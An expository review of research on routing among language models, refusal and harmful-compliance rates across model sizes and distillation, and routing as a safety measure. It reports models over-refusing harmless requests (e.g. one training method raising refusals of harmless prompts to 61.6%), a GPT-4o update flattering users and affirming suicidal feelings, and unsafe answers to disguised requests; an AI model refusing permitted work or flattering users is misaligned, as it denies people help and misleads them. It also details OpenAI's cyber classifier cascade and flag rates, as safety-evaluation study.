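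Routing bears on only one part of Drexler's prediction, that different tasks will end up with different systems. It would support him if each model in a roster were clearly the best at its own tasks, and count against him if one model were the best at nearly everything and companies used the others only to save money. Either way, we would learn little about services that develop other services, or about whether a collection of services could match a general agent on a long project.

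### Cost tiers or task specialties

The invented scores below illustrate each case. The large, medium and small models differ in cost, while models X, Y and Z are specialists that all cost the same.

| Task | Large | Medium | Small | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 90% | 75% | 40% | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| Summaries | 95% | 93% | 90% | 70% | 92% | 65% |
| Contract review | 85% | 70% | 45% | 50% | 62% | 88% |
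| Average | 90.0% | 79.3% | 58.3% | 70.0% | 71.3% | 69.3% |

The tiers rank in the same order in every row, so picking the best model for each task averages 90%, the same as using the large model alone. A router could still save a lot of money by sending summaries to the small model, which is only five points worse at them. The specialists' order changes from row to row, and picking the best one for each task averages 90%, compared with 71.3% for Y, the best single specialist.

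A company would want a router whether its models were tiers or specialists, so the spread of routing is not in itself evidence for specialized services. A better measure is how much accuracy rises, ignoring price, when each kind of task goes to the model that does it best instead of every task going to the best model overall. In the table, this gain is zero for the tiers and 18.7 points for the specialists. The gain also has to appear on new questions, because luck alone will put different models first on different small tests.

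### How much the rankings change

Wang and colleagues, whose commercial routers lost to a coin toss, also tested for specialization directly. They began with the Rasch model, with ability *a* and difficulty *d* as before, and added a term for special strengths:

*s*(*a* − *d* + *p* · *f*)

Here *s* is the logistic function, *p* lists a model's strengths and weaknesses, and *f* lists how much the query depends on each. If *a* − *d* = 1 and *p* · *f* = 0, the model has a 73% chance of answering correctly. A query that suits the model, with *p* · *f* = 1, raises the chance to 88%, and one that doesn't, with *p* · *f* = −1, lowers it to 50%.

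If models specialized strongly, the extra term would greatly improve predictions of which model gets which query right. Allowing for eight kinds of strength reduced prediction error only from 0.27 to 0.24, with a margin of error of 0.02 on each figure. (The error is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability given to what actually happened, so the typical *q* rose from about 76% to 79%.) The test also favored specialization, because Wang and colleagues fitted each model's strengths on the evaluation queries and inferred what a query called for partly from how other models did on it, which a working router can't know.

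This is good evidence that models sold for general use differ mainly in overall ability, but it doesn't show how much a model built for one task would add. Wang and colleagues note that specialization can still matter when choosing among frontier models. It also mattered in SPROUT, an older and more varied collection of results from 13 models, where choosing a model by the question's source worked better than choosing by its difficulty.

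Li and colleagues read their own results as clear evidence that models have complementary strengths. None of their 20 small models was best at everything. Several came from developers who had tuned them for one subject, so their scores show whether such models lead in that subject:

| Model | Tuned for | Short programs (MBPP) | Harder programming (LiveCodeBench) | Finance (FinQA) | Medicine (MedQA) |
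|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Programming | 76.0% | 27.9% | 63.2% | 48.8% |
| Fin-R1 | Finance | 69.0% | 6.8% | 68.7% | 63.2% |
| UltraMedical | Medicine | 53.9% | 13.4% | 54.6% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | General use | 54.7% | 67.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |

Qwen3-8B, the general model, beat the finance model at finance and the medical model at medicine. UltraMedical did only slightly better on medical questions than an ordinary Llama model of the same size, which scored 68.3%. Only the programming model beat Qwen3-8B in its own field, and only on short programs. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the specialists, since Qwen3-8B is newer than some of them and can reason at length before it answers. But it does show that models can differ in their strengths in ways that don't match the subjects their developers intended.

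In Li and colleagues' results, Qwen3-8B had the highest average score of the 20 small models across all 15 tests, at 69.2%. We calculate from their scores that picking the best model for each test would have raised the average to 73.2%, a gain of 3.9 points. More than 60% of that gain comes from two tests of writing short programs.

The result is similar for the 13 flagship models. GPT-5 came first or tied for first on seven of ten tests and averaged 65.6%, while using the best model for each test would average 68.8%. More than half of this 3.2-point gain comes from SWE-Bench, a collection of real software problems, where GPT-5 scored 15.8% and both Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34.6%. Both gains are slightly overstated because they depend on choosing the best model for each test after seeing the scores.

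The strongest evidence for specialties comes from programming. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Router*, ran eight models on nine kinds of short coding task, and five models came first on at least one. Claude Opus 4.6 led at completing code with 83.7%, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 60.2%. At writing tests for software, Qwen3-Max scored 78.9% and Opus 38.8%, although Opus costs about four times as much per token. If the models differed only by cost tier, Opus would have scored higher on both tasks. But the scores for writing tests are less certain than those for completing code, because they come from an indirect measure and an AI judge rather than from running the code.

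Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the differences held up. They found the best model for each kind of task on 7,080 questions, then used those models on 2,919 new ones. This approach averaged 47.5%, compared with 43.8% for using Opus throughout. Some models lost their lead on the new questions. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had led at designing algorithms with 47.2%, but it scored 26.5% on the new questions and came seventh of eight. Part of the drop comes from missing answers, which were counted as wrong.

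Matching models to kinds of task adds three to four points in these three comparisons. That is much closer to the gain for the invented tiers than to the gain for the invented specialists.

Longer tasks favored a single general model even more. On 176 agentic programming tasks, which involve planning, finding files and repeated debugging, GPT-5.4 alone completed 75.0%, compared with 62.5% for Zhou and colleagues' router and 57.1% for Opus. GPT-5.4 also had a lower price per token than Opus. Opus had been slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 on the short tasks, so the ranking changed again, but one good generalist was the best choice for the long tasks.

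### Questions that every model gets wrong

Specialists ought to make up for one another's failures, so another way to look for them is to count the questions that no model can answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, did this with up to 67 models from 21 providers. If the best single model has accuracy *a* and all models are wrong on a share *β* of questions, then no router can gain more than

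(1 − *β*) − *a*

| Test | Models | Questions | Best single model | All models wrong | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 5.2% | 11.2 points |
| Programming contests | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 7.9% | 9.6 points |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, multiple choice) | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 0% | 15.4 points |

The share of mathematics questions that all 67 models got wrong was about 2.5 times what Chen expected from how often pairs of models failed together. Some questions seem to be hard for every model. Suppose all models fail on the same 5% of questions, and each independently fails on 30% of the rest. Two models would both fail on 13.6% of questions. Ten models would all fail on just over 5%, and adding more would hardly lower that share.

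These shared failures suggest that today's models have similar limits, as one would expect of generalists. But the evidence is thin, because the 5.2% rests on only 17 questions and the 7.9% on five. Real specialists could also share failures on questions outside all their specialties.

The possible gains in the table are larger than the three to four points from matching models to tasks. They assume a perfect choice of model for every question, so they include lucky guesses, especially on the multiple-choice science test. When Chen asked 79 of the test's questions without the answer options, every model failed on ten of them.

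Drexler's account depends on whether anyone can tell beforehand which model will be right. If models have true specialties, this should be easy, because legal questions, for example, are usually easy to recognize. Chen tested four routers on 15 models and an easier mix of questions, where perfect routing would have added 4.4 points. The best router achieved 9% of that gain, too little to distinguish from zero. Another router used GPT-5-mini, which received a description of every model's strengths and picked the same model, the best overall, for every question. Chen concludes that prompts carry little information about which model will succeed where the others fail.

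Zhou and colleagues found that the kind of coding task helps predict which model to use. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the router, the models it chose scored 41.4% on average. When it also received each model's past results by kind of task, the average rose to 47.7%. A perfect choice for each question would have reached 57.0%, so most of the possible gain depended on differences that the kind of task didn't reveal.

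Two smaller findings also fit cost tiers better than specialties. *Scrouting* (2026) compared which software problems different models solved. On three benchmarks, the strongest model solved 94%, 91% and 77% of the problems that weaker models solved. Among frontier models from different companies, the overlap was 90% to 93%. Such figures can be misleading, since a model that solves 80% of all problems would solve about 80% of the problems another model solved by chance. An overlap well above the strongest model's overall score would be better evidence.

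*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gave 615 business questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Sonnet had the highest average score, 88.4%. Choosing the best of the three answers to each question would have raised that average by only 4.5 points, and on 7% of questions no model scored above 70%.

### What people use different models for

Customers' choices might show strengths that benchmarks miss. OpenRouter's *State of AI* (2025) sorted the traffic on the company's gateway by task and found that programming grew from 11% of all tokens in May 2025 to around 50% in November. Open models were used mostly for roleplay, which made up 52% of the tokens they processed, while programming made up only 15% to 20%. OpenAI was the only provider with a significant share of its traffic in science.

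Customers use different models for different tasks, as one would expect if models were specialized, but they may have other reasons. Roleplay uses many tokens and earns most users nothing, so they may choose open models for their low price. They may also choose them because closed models refuse some of the scenes they want. Scientists may have stayed with the first chatbot they tried. If half of all traffic is programming, every AI developer has a reason to make its general model good at programming, which would make the models more alike.

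More recent traffic suggests that price matters a great deal. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) reports that Chinese open models went from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage in March to more than half within a few months, while OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60%. Cheaper general models explain such a quick shift more easily than new specialties do. OpenRouter warns that a high token total shows how much people use a model, not which model is best for a task, partly because some models write longer answers than others.

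### Specialized versions of general models

Several developers build specialist models, though benchmarks of general models can't show how common they are. OpenAI has offered two security models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and later GPT-6 Cyber, and charges twice as much for GPT-6 Cyber as for the general GPT-6 Astra. If customers wanted only cost tiers, they wouldn't pay more for a model with a narrower purpose. This is evidence of demand for specialized models, but not necessarily for greater skill, since a security model may differ from the general one mainly in which requests it accepts, and customers may be paying for that.

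The separate chat and work versions of GPT-5.6 Sol also show specialization behind a single name. OpenAI evidently found that one set of parameters did not suit both uses equally well, even as it merged its fast and reasoning models for chat. Because the two versions share a name and a place in the price list, they look more like late adjustments to one general model than like separate services that work together.

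Small task models fit Drexler's description much better. A model that turns scanned pages into text has a defined input and a defined result, and it can't do anything else. Phones already contain hundreds of such models, and Belcak and colleagues expect small models to take over most calls in agents. But so far these specialists mostly do narrow, repetitive work. They show that bounded services are useful, but not that a collection of them could replace a general model on difficult or unfamiliar tasks.

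Many of the specialist models also learned from a general model, as the message sorter and Apple's models did. This resembles Drexler's services that develop other services, except that here a general model does the developing. Since the specialists depend on that model, these examples don't show that AI can advance without a general model.

### Many services on one model

A defender of Drexler can reply that the number of models doesn't matter, because a service is defined by its task and several services can run on the same model. Suppose the company with the support assistant uses Sonnet 5.5 in three programs. One explains invoices and may read customers' accounts. Another approves refunds of up to $50. A third translates messages and has no access to any records. Each has its own instructions, tools, permissions and tests, and stops when its task is finished, so the company has three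 bounded services running on one model.

On this view, evidence that models are cost tiers only slightly weakens Drexler's account. Companies may well organize AI as services even if a single general model is best at everything. Tools and permissions can also separate services more sharply than differences in skill do. A translation program without access to the payment system can't issue a refund, however capable its model is.

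If the number of models doesn't matter, as this reply claims, then the spread of products that route work among many models isn't evidence for or against Drexler's prediction. The prediction also becomes much weaker, because it rules out very little. It would fit one general model doing all the world's office work as well as it fits a world of separate specialists, since the general model would count as thousands of services if people gave it the work in separate pieces.

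It also matters what limits a service. A page parser is limited by its training, so nobody could turn it into a general agent by changing its permissions. Only instructions and access limit the refund program. If the company gave the same model a broader goal, more tools and more time, it would have something close to the general agent that Drexler thought unnecessary. His recommendation can still make sense, but people would have to keep choosing to limit the model, because it would no longer be limited by its abilities.

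Comparing one general agent with a set of bounded services on the same long projects would provide better evidence. The few results so far are not encouraging for services. In Xinlin Wang's tests of small open models, teams of agents cost more than a single agent with tools and performed little better. One general model also did best on Zhou and colleagues' agentic tasks, but their router chose among general models, so this was not a test of specialists.

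It would also help to know how much freedom agents have in practice: how long they run, what they may change, and whether a person or the model sets the next task. The agentic share of OpenRouter's traffic, about three quarters in October, doesn't measure this, because an access key labeled agentic may belong to a program that fixes one kind of bug and then stops, or to one that runs a whole software project.

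## Refusals and harmful answers across sizes and distilled versions

The models in a roster may refuse different requests, whether they are specialists or cost tiers, and most routers don't account for this. How much it matters depends on how far large and small models differ and how distillation affects a small model's refusals.

### Two error rates and one misleading score

A model can fail in two opposite ways, by harmful compliance or by over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measure the two separately:

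- over-refusal rate = refusals of harmless prompts ÷ all harmless prompts
- harmful compliance rate = unsafe answers to dangerous prompts ÷ all dangerous prompts

A model that refuses everything scores 0% on harmful compliance and 100% on over-refusal. The harmful compliance rate counts only unsafe answers, so a reply that explains what is wrong with a hateful question does not raise it.

Al Hasan and Biswas collected about 7.1 million responses from 21 open models on four benchmarks and used two of those models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, to grade every response. The table shows four of the models on OR-Bench, a benchmark best known for harmless requests that look risky.

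| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen did well on both over-refusal and harmful compliance, while Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both. Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) found a weak trade-off among more than 120 models. Models that refused more harmless requests tended to give fewer unsafe answers, with a correlation of −0.22 for ordinary dangerous prompts and −0.39 for disguised or manipulative ones. This is compatible with the correlation of −0.03 across 21 models, because with so few models the margin of error runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. Even a correlation of −0.39 explains only about 15% of the variation between models, so developers are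 not forced to choose between refusing harmless requests and giving unsafe answers.

A single safety score can hide large changes in the rates of both harmful answers and over-refusal. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) averages three tests of harmful answers and one of over-refusal. The paper applies DirectRefusal, one of the methods it compares, to Qwen3-1.7B. This method trains a model to refuse harmful requests immediately after a fixed line of reasoning. Lower is better in every row.

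| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful answers) | 52.7% | 38.5% |
| StrongReject (harmful answers) | 36.1% | 5.8% |
| WildJailbreak (harmful answers) | 51.1% | 35.8% |
| XSTest (harmless requests refused) | 1.2% | 61.6% |
| Average | 35.3% | 35.4% |

The model now gave far fewer harmful answers, but it also refused most of the XSTest requests, which are harmless but worded to sound dangerous. The average hardly changed because three of the four tests measure harmful answers, and a 20-point fall in those cancelled out a 60-point rise in over-refusal.

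Even when refusals of harmless prompts and compliance with harmful ones are reported separately, the overall rates can hide differences between social groups. On ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those about Jewish people. In one case, a related Llama model refused to respond to a user who had said only that they were proud to be Jewish. Airavata had the highest harmful compliance rate for any group, at 9.0% on prompts attacking people with mental disabilities.

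### Size within a model family

Deniz and colleagues ran 46 tests in nine groups, three of which concern refusals. Higher scores are better throughout the table, so a high score in the second column means that the model answers most harmless requests.

| Model | Safe responses to dangerous prompts | Harmless requests answered | Resistance to disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 94.8 | 69.0 | 54.5 |
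| Qwen3.5, 2B | 96.3 | 72.9 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 85.2 | 78.5 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 85.6 | 79.6 | 99.5 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 93.8 | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 93.2 | 90.0 | 49.2 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 92.7 | 94.6 | 48.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 97.0 | 81.9 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 94.3 | 93.8 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 94.1 | 94.0 | 47.8 |
| gpt-oss, 20B | 97.5 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| gpt-oss, 120B | 98.2 | 72.4 | 91.9 |

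In the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the smallest models refused the most harmless requests, and most of the improvement came by 3 or 4 billion parameters. Size made little difference to the first column, apart from the 11-point drop between the 2B and 4B Qwen models. The drop comes from two of the nine tests behind the score, which use OpenAI's moderation data and a toxicity scorer. The 4B model scored 41% and 29% on these, and at least 98% on the other seven, so the drop doesn't show that larger Qwen models answer more dangerous requests.

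The last column has no common pattern. Larger Qwen models resisted disguised requests much better than small ones, while larger Gemma and Llama models did somewhat worse. One possible reason is that very small models don't understand disguised requests well enough to give harmful answers.

OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, behaved very similarly, and both were cautious. On OR-Bench's 1,319 harmless but risky-looking prompts, the larger model answered only 15% and the smaller one 23%.

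Deniz and colleagues conclude that safety requires at least about 4 billion parameters, and that above this size, training matters more than size. But they base the threshold on the average of all nine groups, which also cover factual accuracy, secure code and privacy, so it is not a threshold for refusals. In their rankings, "GPT-5" is GPT-5-mini and "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5, so these scores are for the cheaper tiers, not the flagships.

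The scores of the two Haiku models support the claim about training. From Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5, the score for answering harmless requests rose from 67.2 to 82.3, and the score for resisting disguised harmful requests rose from 70.5 to 98.5. The score on plainly dangerous prompts fell only from 99.3 to 97.0.

Al Hasan and Biswas likewise report that refusals vary less within families than between them. Over-refusal on ToxiGen was 6.6% for Llama-2-7B and 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, while harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. Over-refusal also stayed low across generations of Qwen models. However, the difference between families was not statistically significant with so few models per family (*p* = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance).

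Model size had a large effect in other tests of Qwen models. Lee and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models before any extra safety training. Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier, graded one response to each dangerous prompt, and another classifier, WildGuard, detected refusals of harmless prompts.

| Model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.4% | 66.5% | 52.8% | 5.2% |
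| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.7% | 36.1% | 51.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% | 8.3% | 43.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% | 4.5% | 38.4% | 0.4% |

The larger models make both errors less often. All four were distilled from larger Qwen3 models by the same process, so size is probably the main reason for the difference.

This conflicts with the idea that one model can represent its whole family, but less with the measurements behind that idea. The Llama models that Al Hasan and Biswas compared across generations all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the comparison shows little about the effect of size. Their harmful compliance on ToxiGen was also so close to zero that it could hardly vary. Training seems to set a family's general behavior, while size can still change the error rates greatly, especially below 4 billion parameters. A developer therefore can't assume that a small model refuses what a larger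 model in the same family refuses.

### Before and after distillation

Distillation can weaken refusals even when the training data contain nothing dangerous. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small, already safety-trained models, each with a larger model from its own family as the teacher, on a standard set of about 15,000 harmless instructions. Half of the training loss came from the reference answers and half from the teacher's probabilities.

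They did this in both a chat format, in which special markers separate the user's message from the assistant's reply, and plain text without markers. All the models received the tests in chat format, as they would in a product. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model complied with, as judged by each benchmark's own grader.

| Student and test | Before | After training in chat format | After training in plain text |
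|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

Training in chat format did more damage in every row, but it also taught the students more. The Llama student's score for following ordinary instructions rose from 19.8 to 29.0 after training in chat format and to 24.8 after training in plain text. A developer who distills a model to make it more useful therefore has a reason to choose chat format despite the greater risk.

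In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on refusals solves the problem. They gave OpenAI's o1-mini, the teacher, about 28,000 dangerous prompts in ten languages and trained smaller models on its responses. They then tested these students on 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the grader. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. The last column of the table shows a second experiment, in which some of the students learned only from the teacher's simplest refusals.

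| Student | Before | After training on all responses | After training on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.8% | 11.6% | not tested |
| Llama-2-13B | 3.2% | 11.6% | not tested |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 7.7% | not tested |

Unsafe answers became more common in all six models after training on the full set. The rise for Llama-3-8B was not statistically significant, but repeated runs confirmed the rises for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. The grader, GPT-4o, was reasonably reliable. It judged 150 responses unsafe in a sample of 300, while people judged 136 unsafe.

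Some of the rise in unsafe answers came from better language skills. Before distillation, 87% of Qwen3-8B's answers in Swahili were irrelevant or garbled. After distillation, fewer were irrelevant or garbled and more were unsafe. The earlier rate of unsafe answers in Swahili was low partly because of the model's poor comprehension of the questions.

Distillation can also reduce harmful answers. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared six models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1 with the Qwen and Llama models they were built on. On a set of risky questions in Chinese, the average share of harmful answers fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. Refusals fell slightly, from 60.7% to 59.4%, and responses the researchers classed as responsible fell from 55.6% to 50.7%.

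The effect of distillation on harmful answers depended on how often each model gave them beforehand. A small model specialized in mathematics improved most, from 15.8% harmful answers to 7.1%. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B gave none before distillation, and 1.3% and 0.9% after it. The percentages imply a test of 463 questions, so these increases amount to six and four answers.

Three of the studies tested DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, with very different results. In the Chinese test, its harmful answers fell from 3.7% to 3.0%. In *aiXamine*, its score for safe responses to dangerous prompts fell from 96.6 to 73.4 compared with the original Llama model, while its score for answering harmless requests barely changed (90.3 to 89.2). Lee and colleagues found that it gave harmful answers to 52% of HarmBench prompts.

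The choice of grader adds to such differences. Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two graders largely agreed on over-refusal but often disagreed on what counted as harmful compliance. Comparing the same model before and after training, on one test with one grader, is therefore far more informative than comparing rates from different studies.

### Four proposed causes

If a student's training data contain no refusals, nothing in the training reinforces refusing. The experiment on harmless instructions fits this explanation, and adding safety examples reduces harmful answers, as the next part shows. But the absence of refusals can't be the whole cause, because o1-mini's students got worse after training on many refusals.

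Another explanation is that new training overwrites the old safety training. Budathoki and colleagues tested part of this directly by measuring the same models before and after training. They also examined the students' internals and found that training in chat format made them worse at separating harmful from harmless prompts, while plain-text training largely preserved the distinction. A wider loss of earlier abilities would also fit this explanation, and o1-mini's students did get worse at school mathematics, with Llama-3-8B falling from 70.4% to 62.6%.

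The details of the mechanism are less certain. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format causes most of the damage. However, when only the student or only the teacher used the chat format, harmful compliance stayed within 2.3 points of its starting rate in both families tested. The large losses appeared only when the two models used the same format. Perhaps a mismatch makes distillation less effective, reducing both its benefits and its harms.

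Small models may also lack the capacity to judge ambiguous requests. The Qwen3 results by size are consistent with this, but none of these studies tested this capacity separately from everything else that changes with size. But before distillation, Gemma-2-2B gave unsafe answers to 5.0% of the multilingual prompts, fewer than Llama-3-8B, which is four times its size. A 2-billion-parameter model can evidently learn to refuse well, though it may lose this ability more easily than a larger one.

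A student model may imitate its teacher's style of reasoning or writing without acquiring its judgment. Some safe responses from o1-mini, the teacher, were careful discussions of sensitive subjects rather than plain refusals. Asked whether Hitler had any good ideas, it acknowledged some policies that people cite and explained why they are inseparable from his crimes. The Gemma student copied the balanced tone but listed ideas that had appealed to Germans, including antisemitism.

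Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by removing such discussions, which an AI grader found in 33% of o1-mini's responses. Two of the three students then became safer than before distillation, and Gemma's increase was less than half as large (last column of the multilingual table). This is the most direct test of any of the four causes, but it changed more than one thing. The researchers also removed another 10% of responses that were neither simple refusals nor careful discussions, some of which may have been unsafe, and the students trained on far fewer examples. They didn't measure over-refusal, which could well rise in a model that has seen only short refusals.

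Deniz and colleagues argue that a student model trained only on its teacher's finished text never gets corrections to its own mistakes, so it may memorize exact wording and fail easily when the input changes slightly. Their main evidence is that the distilled Llama-3.1-8B fell from 56.9 to 2.6 on classification tasks with altered wording. These tasks don't involve refusals. Guessing would also score far above 2.6, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers, which is a different problem from misjudging dangerous requests.

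### Adding safety examples, and letting the student write them

The simplest remedy is to train the distilled model again on safety examples, mixed with other material to preserve its abilities. Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom did this for DeepSeek's distilled models with about 50,000 examples of safe answers and step-by-step reasoning. Harmful answers to the Chinese questions fell from 3.1% to 1.6%, and refusals rose from 59% to 67%, above the level before distillation. Programming scores dropped by 0.3 to 4.1 points. The researchers did not test whether the models also refused more harmless questions.

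But safety examples from a larger teacher can backfire. Lee and colleagues compared several kinds of training data on Qwen3-8B. SafeChain uses reasoning and answers from the full DeepSeek-R1. STAR-1 uses 1,000 examples written by a large model according to safety policies and selected by a judge model. The last column averages scores on four mathematics and science tests.

| Training | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
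|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 4.5% | 38.4% | 0.4% | 76.1 |
| DirectRefusal | 24.4% | 1.9% | 28.1% | 37.6% | 78.0 |
| SafeChain | 41.2% | 39.0% | 36.4% | 1.2% | 78.7 |
| STAR-1 | 24.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 6.8% | 78.6 |
| ThinkSafe | 9.1% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 1.2% | 78.4 |

SafeChain raised harmful answers on StrongReject from 4.5% to 39.0%, although its purpose is to make models safer. ThinkSafe, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, did best on harmful answers, and it needs no teacher. It assumes that a model which answers a harmful request can often still recognize the harm. The procedure is:

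1. Give a copy of the student each harmful prompt, with an added instruction that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse.
2. Give it harmless prompts without that instruction.
3. Discard any response that Llama-Guard-3 labels unsafe.
4. Train the student on the rest, without the added instruction, so that it learns to refuse unprompted.

The mathematical argument for using the student's own answers concerns how far training has to move the model. Let *p* be the student's original distribution over answers to a prompt, *α* the share of those answers that pass the safety filter, and *p*⁺ the distribution of the answers that pass. For any set of safe training answers with distribution *r*,

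KL(*r* ‖ *p*) = −log *α* + KL(*r* ‖ *p*⁺)

KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. The first term is the same for every choice of safe answers. The second is zero only if the training answers have the same distribution as the student's own safe answers, and a teacher with a different style makes it larger. The instruction to refuse also shifts the answers somewhat, so the method gets close to the minimum but may not reach it. A small divergence doesn't guarantee that the student keeps its abilities, but the reasoning scores suggest that it mostly did.

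Without the added instruction, the method slightly raised Qwen3-8B's average error rate across the four tests, from 19.6% to 21.3%, whereas the full method lowered it to 4.5%. In the version without the instruction, the researchers sampled five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the student answers safely half the time passes this filter only 3% of the time, so the data consist mostly of cases that the student already handles well.

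These results may overstate ThinkSafe's benefit because Llama-Guard-3 both selected the training data and graded the harmful answers, so the student may have learned partly what that classifier accepts. Selection by the classifier can't explain the whole benefit, since the version without the instruction used it too and gained nothing. STAR-1 did better on average on DeepSeek's distilled Llama model, with 13.6% errors compared with ThinkSafe's 19.1%, though it made the model refuse 12% of harmless requests instead of 1.6%.

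ThinkSafe training reduced the share of harmful answers on HarmBench from 68% to 40% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 35% to 9% for Qwen3-8B. The gap between the two models narrowed only from 33 to 31 points.

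## Routing as a safeguard

Developers also use the differences between models to make a product safer. They can send a sensitive request to a model that should handle it better, as OpenAI did in 2025 with messages from distressed users. If a request looks dangerous, they can send it to a model with less knowledge, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. An attacker then gets weaker help, while a harmless user whose request only looked dangerous still gets an answer.

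### Distressed users in ChatGPT

In spring 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT so flattering that it affirmed users' destructive feelings, including suicidal ones, and OpenAI withdrew the update. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that, as a further precaution, ChatGPT would send a conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 thinking when it detected signs of acute distress, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI said that in its tests reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

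By the end of the month OpenAI was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system chose a model separately for each message and switched away from the user's default model only temporarily. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which is broader than acute distress.

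Many users objected to the switching. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT gave no notice when it switched models, and some people found the switching patronizing. One user's tests suggested that ChatGPT often sent harmless personal messages and questions about the model's own personality to a stricter model labeled "gpt-5-chat-safety", and others reported similar results. These reports don't show how often ChatGPT switched models unnecessarily, but they fit Turley's description of what triggers a switch.

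If a false alarm only brings a slower and more careful answer, OpenAI can accept many false alarms to avoid missing someone in danger. But some users had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, and for them a sudden change of tone during a personal conversation was itself a drawback. Also, because the system chooses a model for each message, a distressed person's next message may go back to the ordinary model if it is less explicit.

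When OpenAI removed ChatGPT's automatic switching for free and Go users in December 2025, those users also lost the distress routing. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model they now got, scored as well as or better than its reasoning models on most safety benchmarks, including those for mental health and emotional reliance. If that is right, the routing was no longer necessary, but the scores are OpenAI's own, and a benchmark average can hide failures in the rare conversations the routing was meant for.

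### Sending dangerous requests to a weaker model

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, was the first that the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the safeguard, which is a small cascade:

1. A fast classifier checks whether a prompt or response concerns cybersecurity at all.
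2. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides whether the content is low-risk, high-risk or plainly harmful.
3. The system can then send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, count the flag against the user's account, or pass the case on for investigation.

OpenAI tuned the system to catch as much dangerous content as possible and accepted more false alarms. On deliberately difficult examples, the second stage flagged 77.8% of the dangerous prompts and 88.8% of the dangerous responses. Only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the responses it flagged were dangerous.

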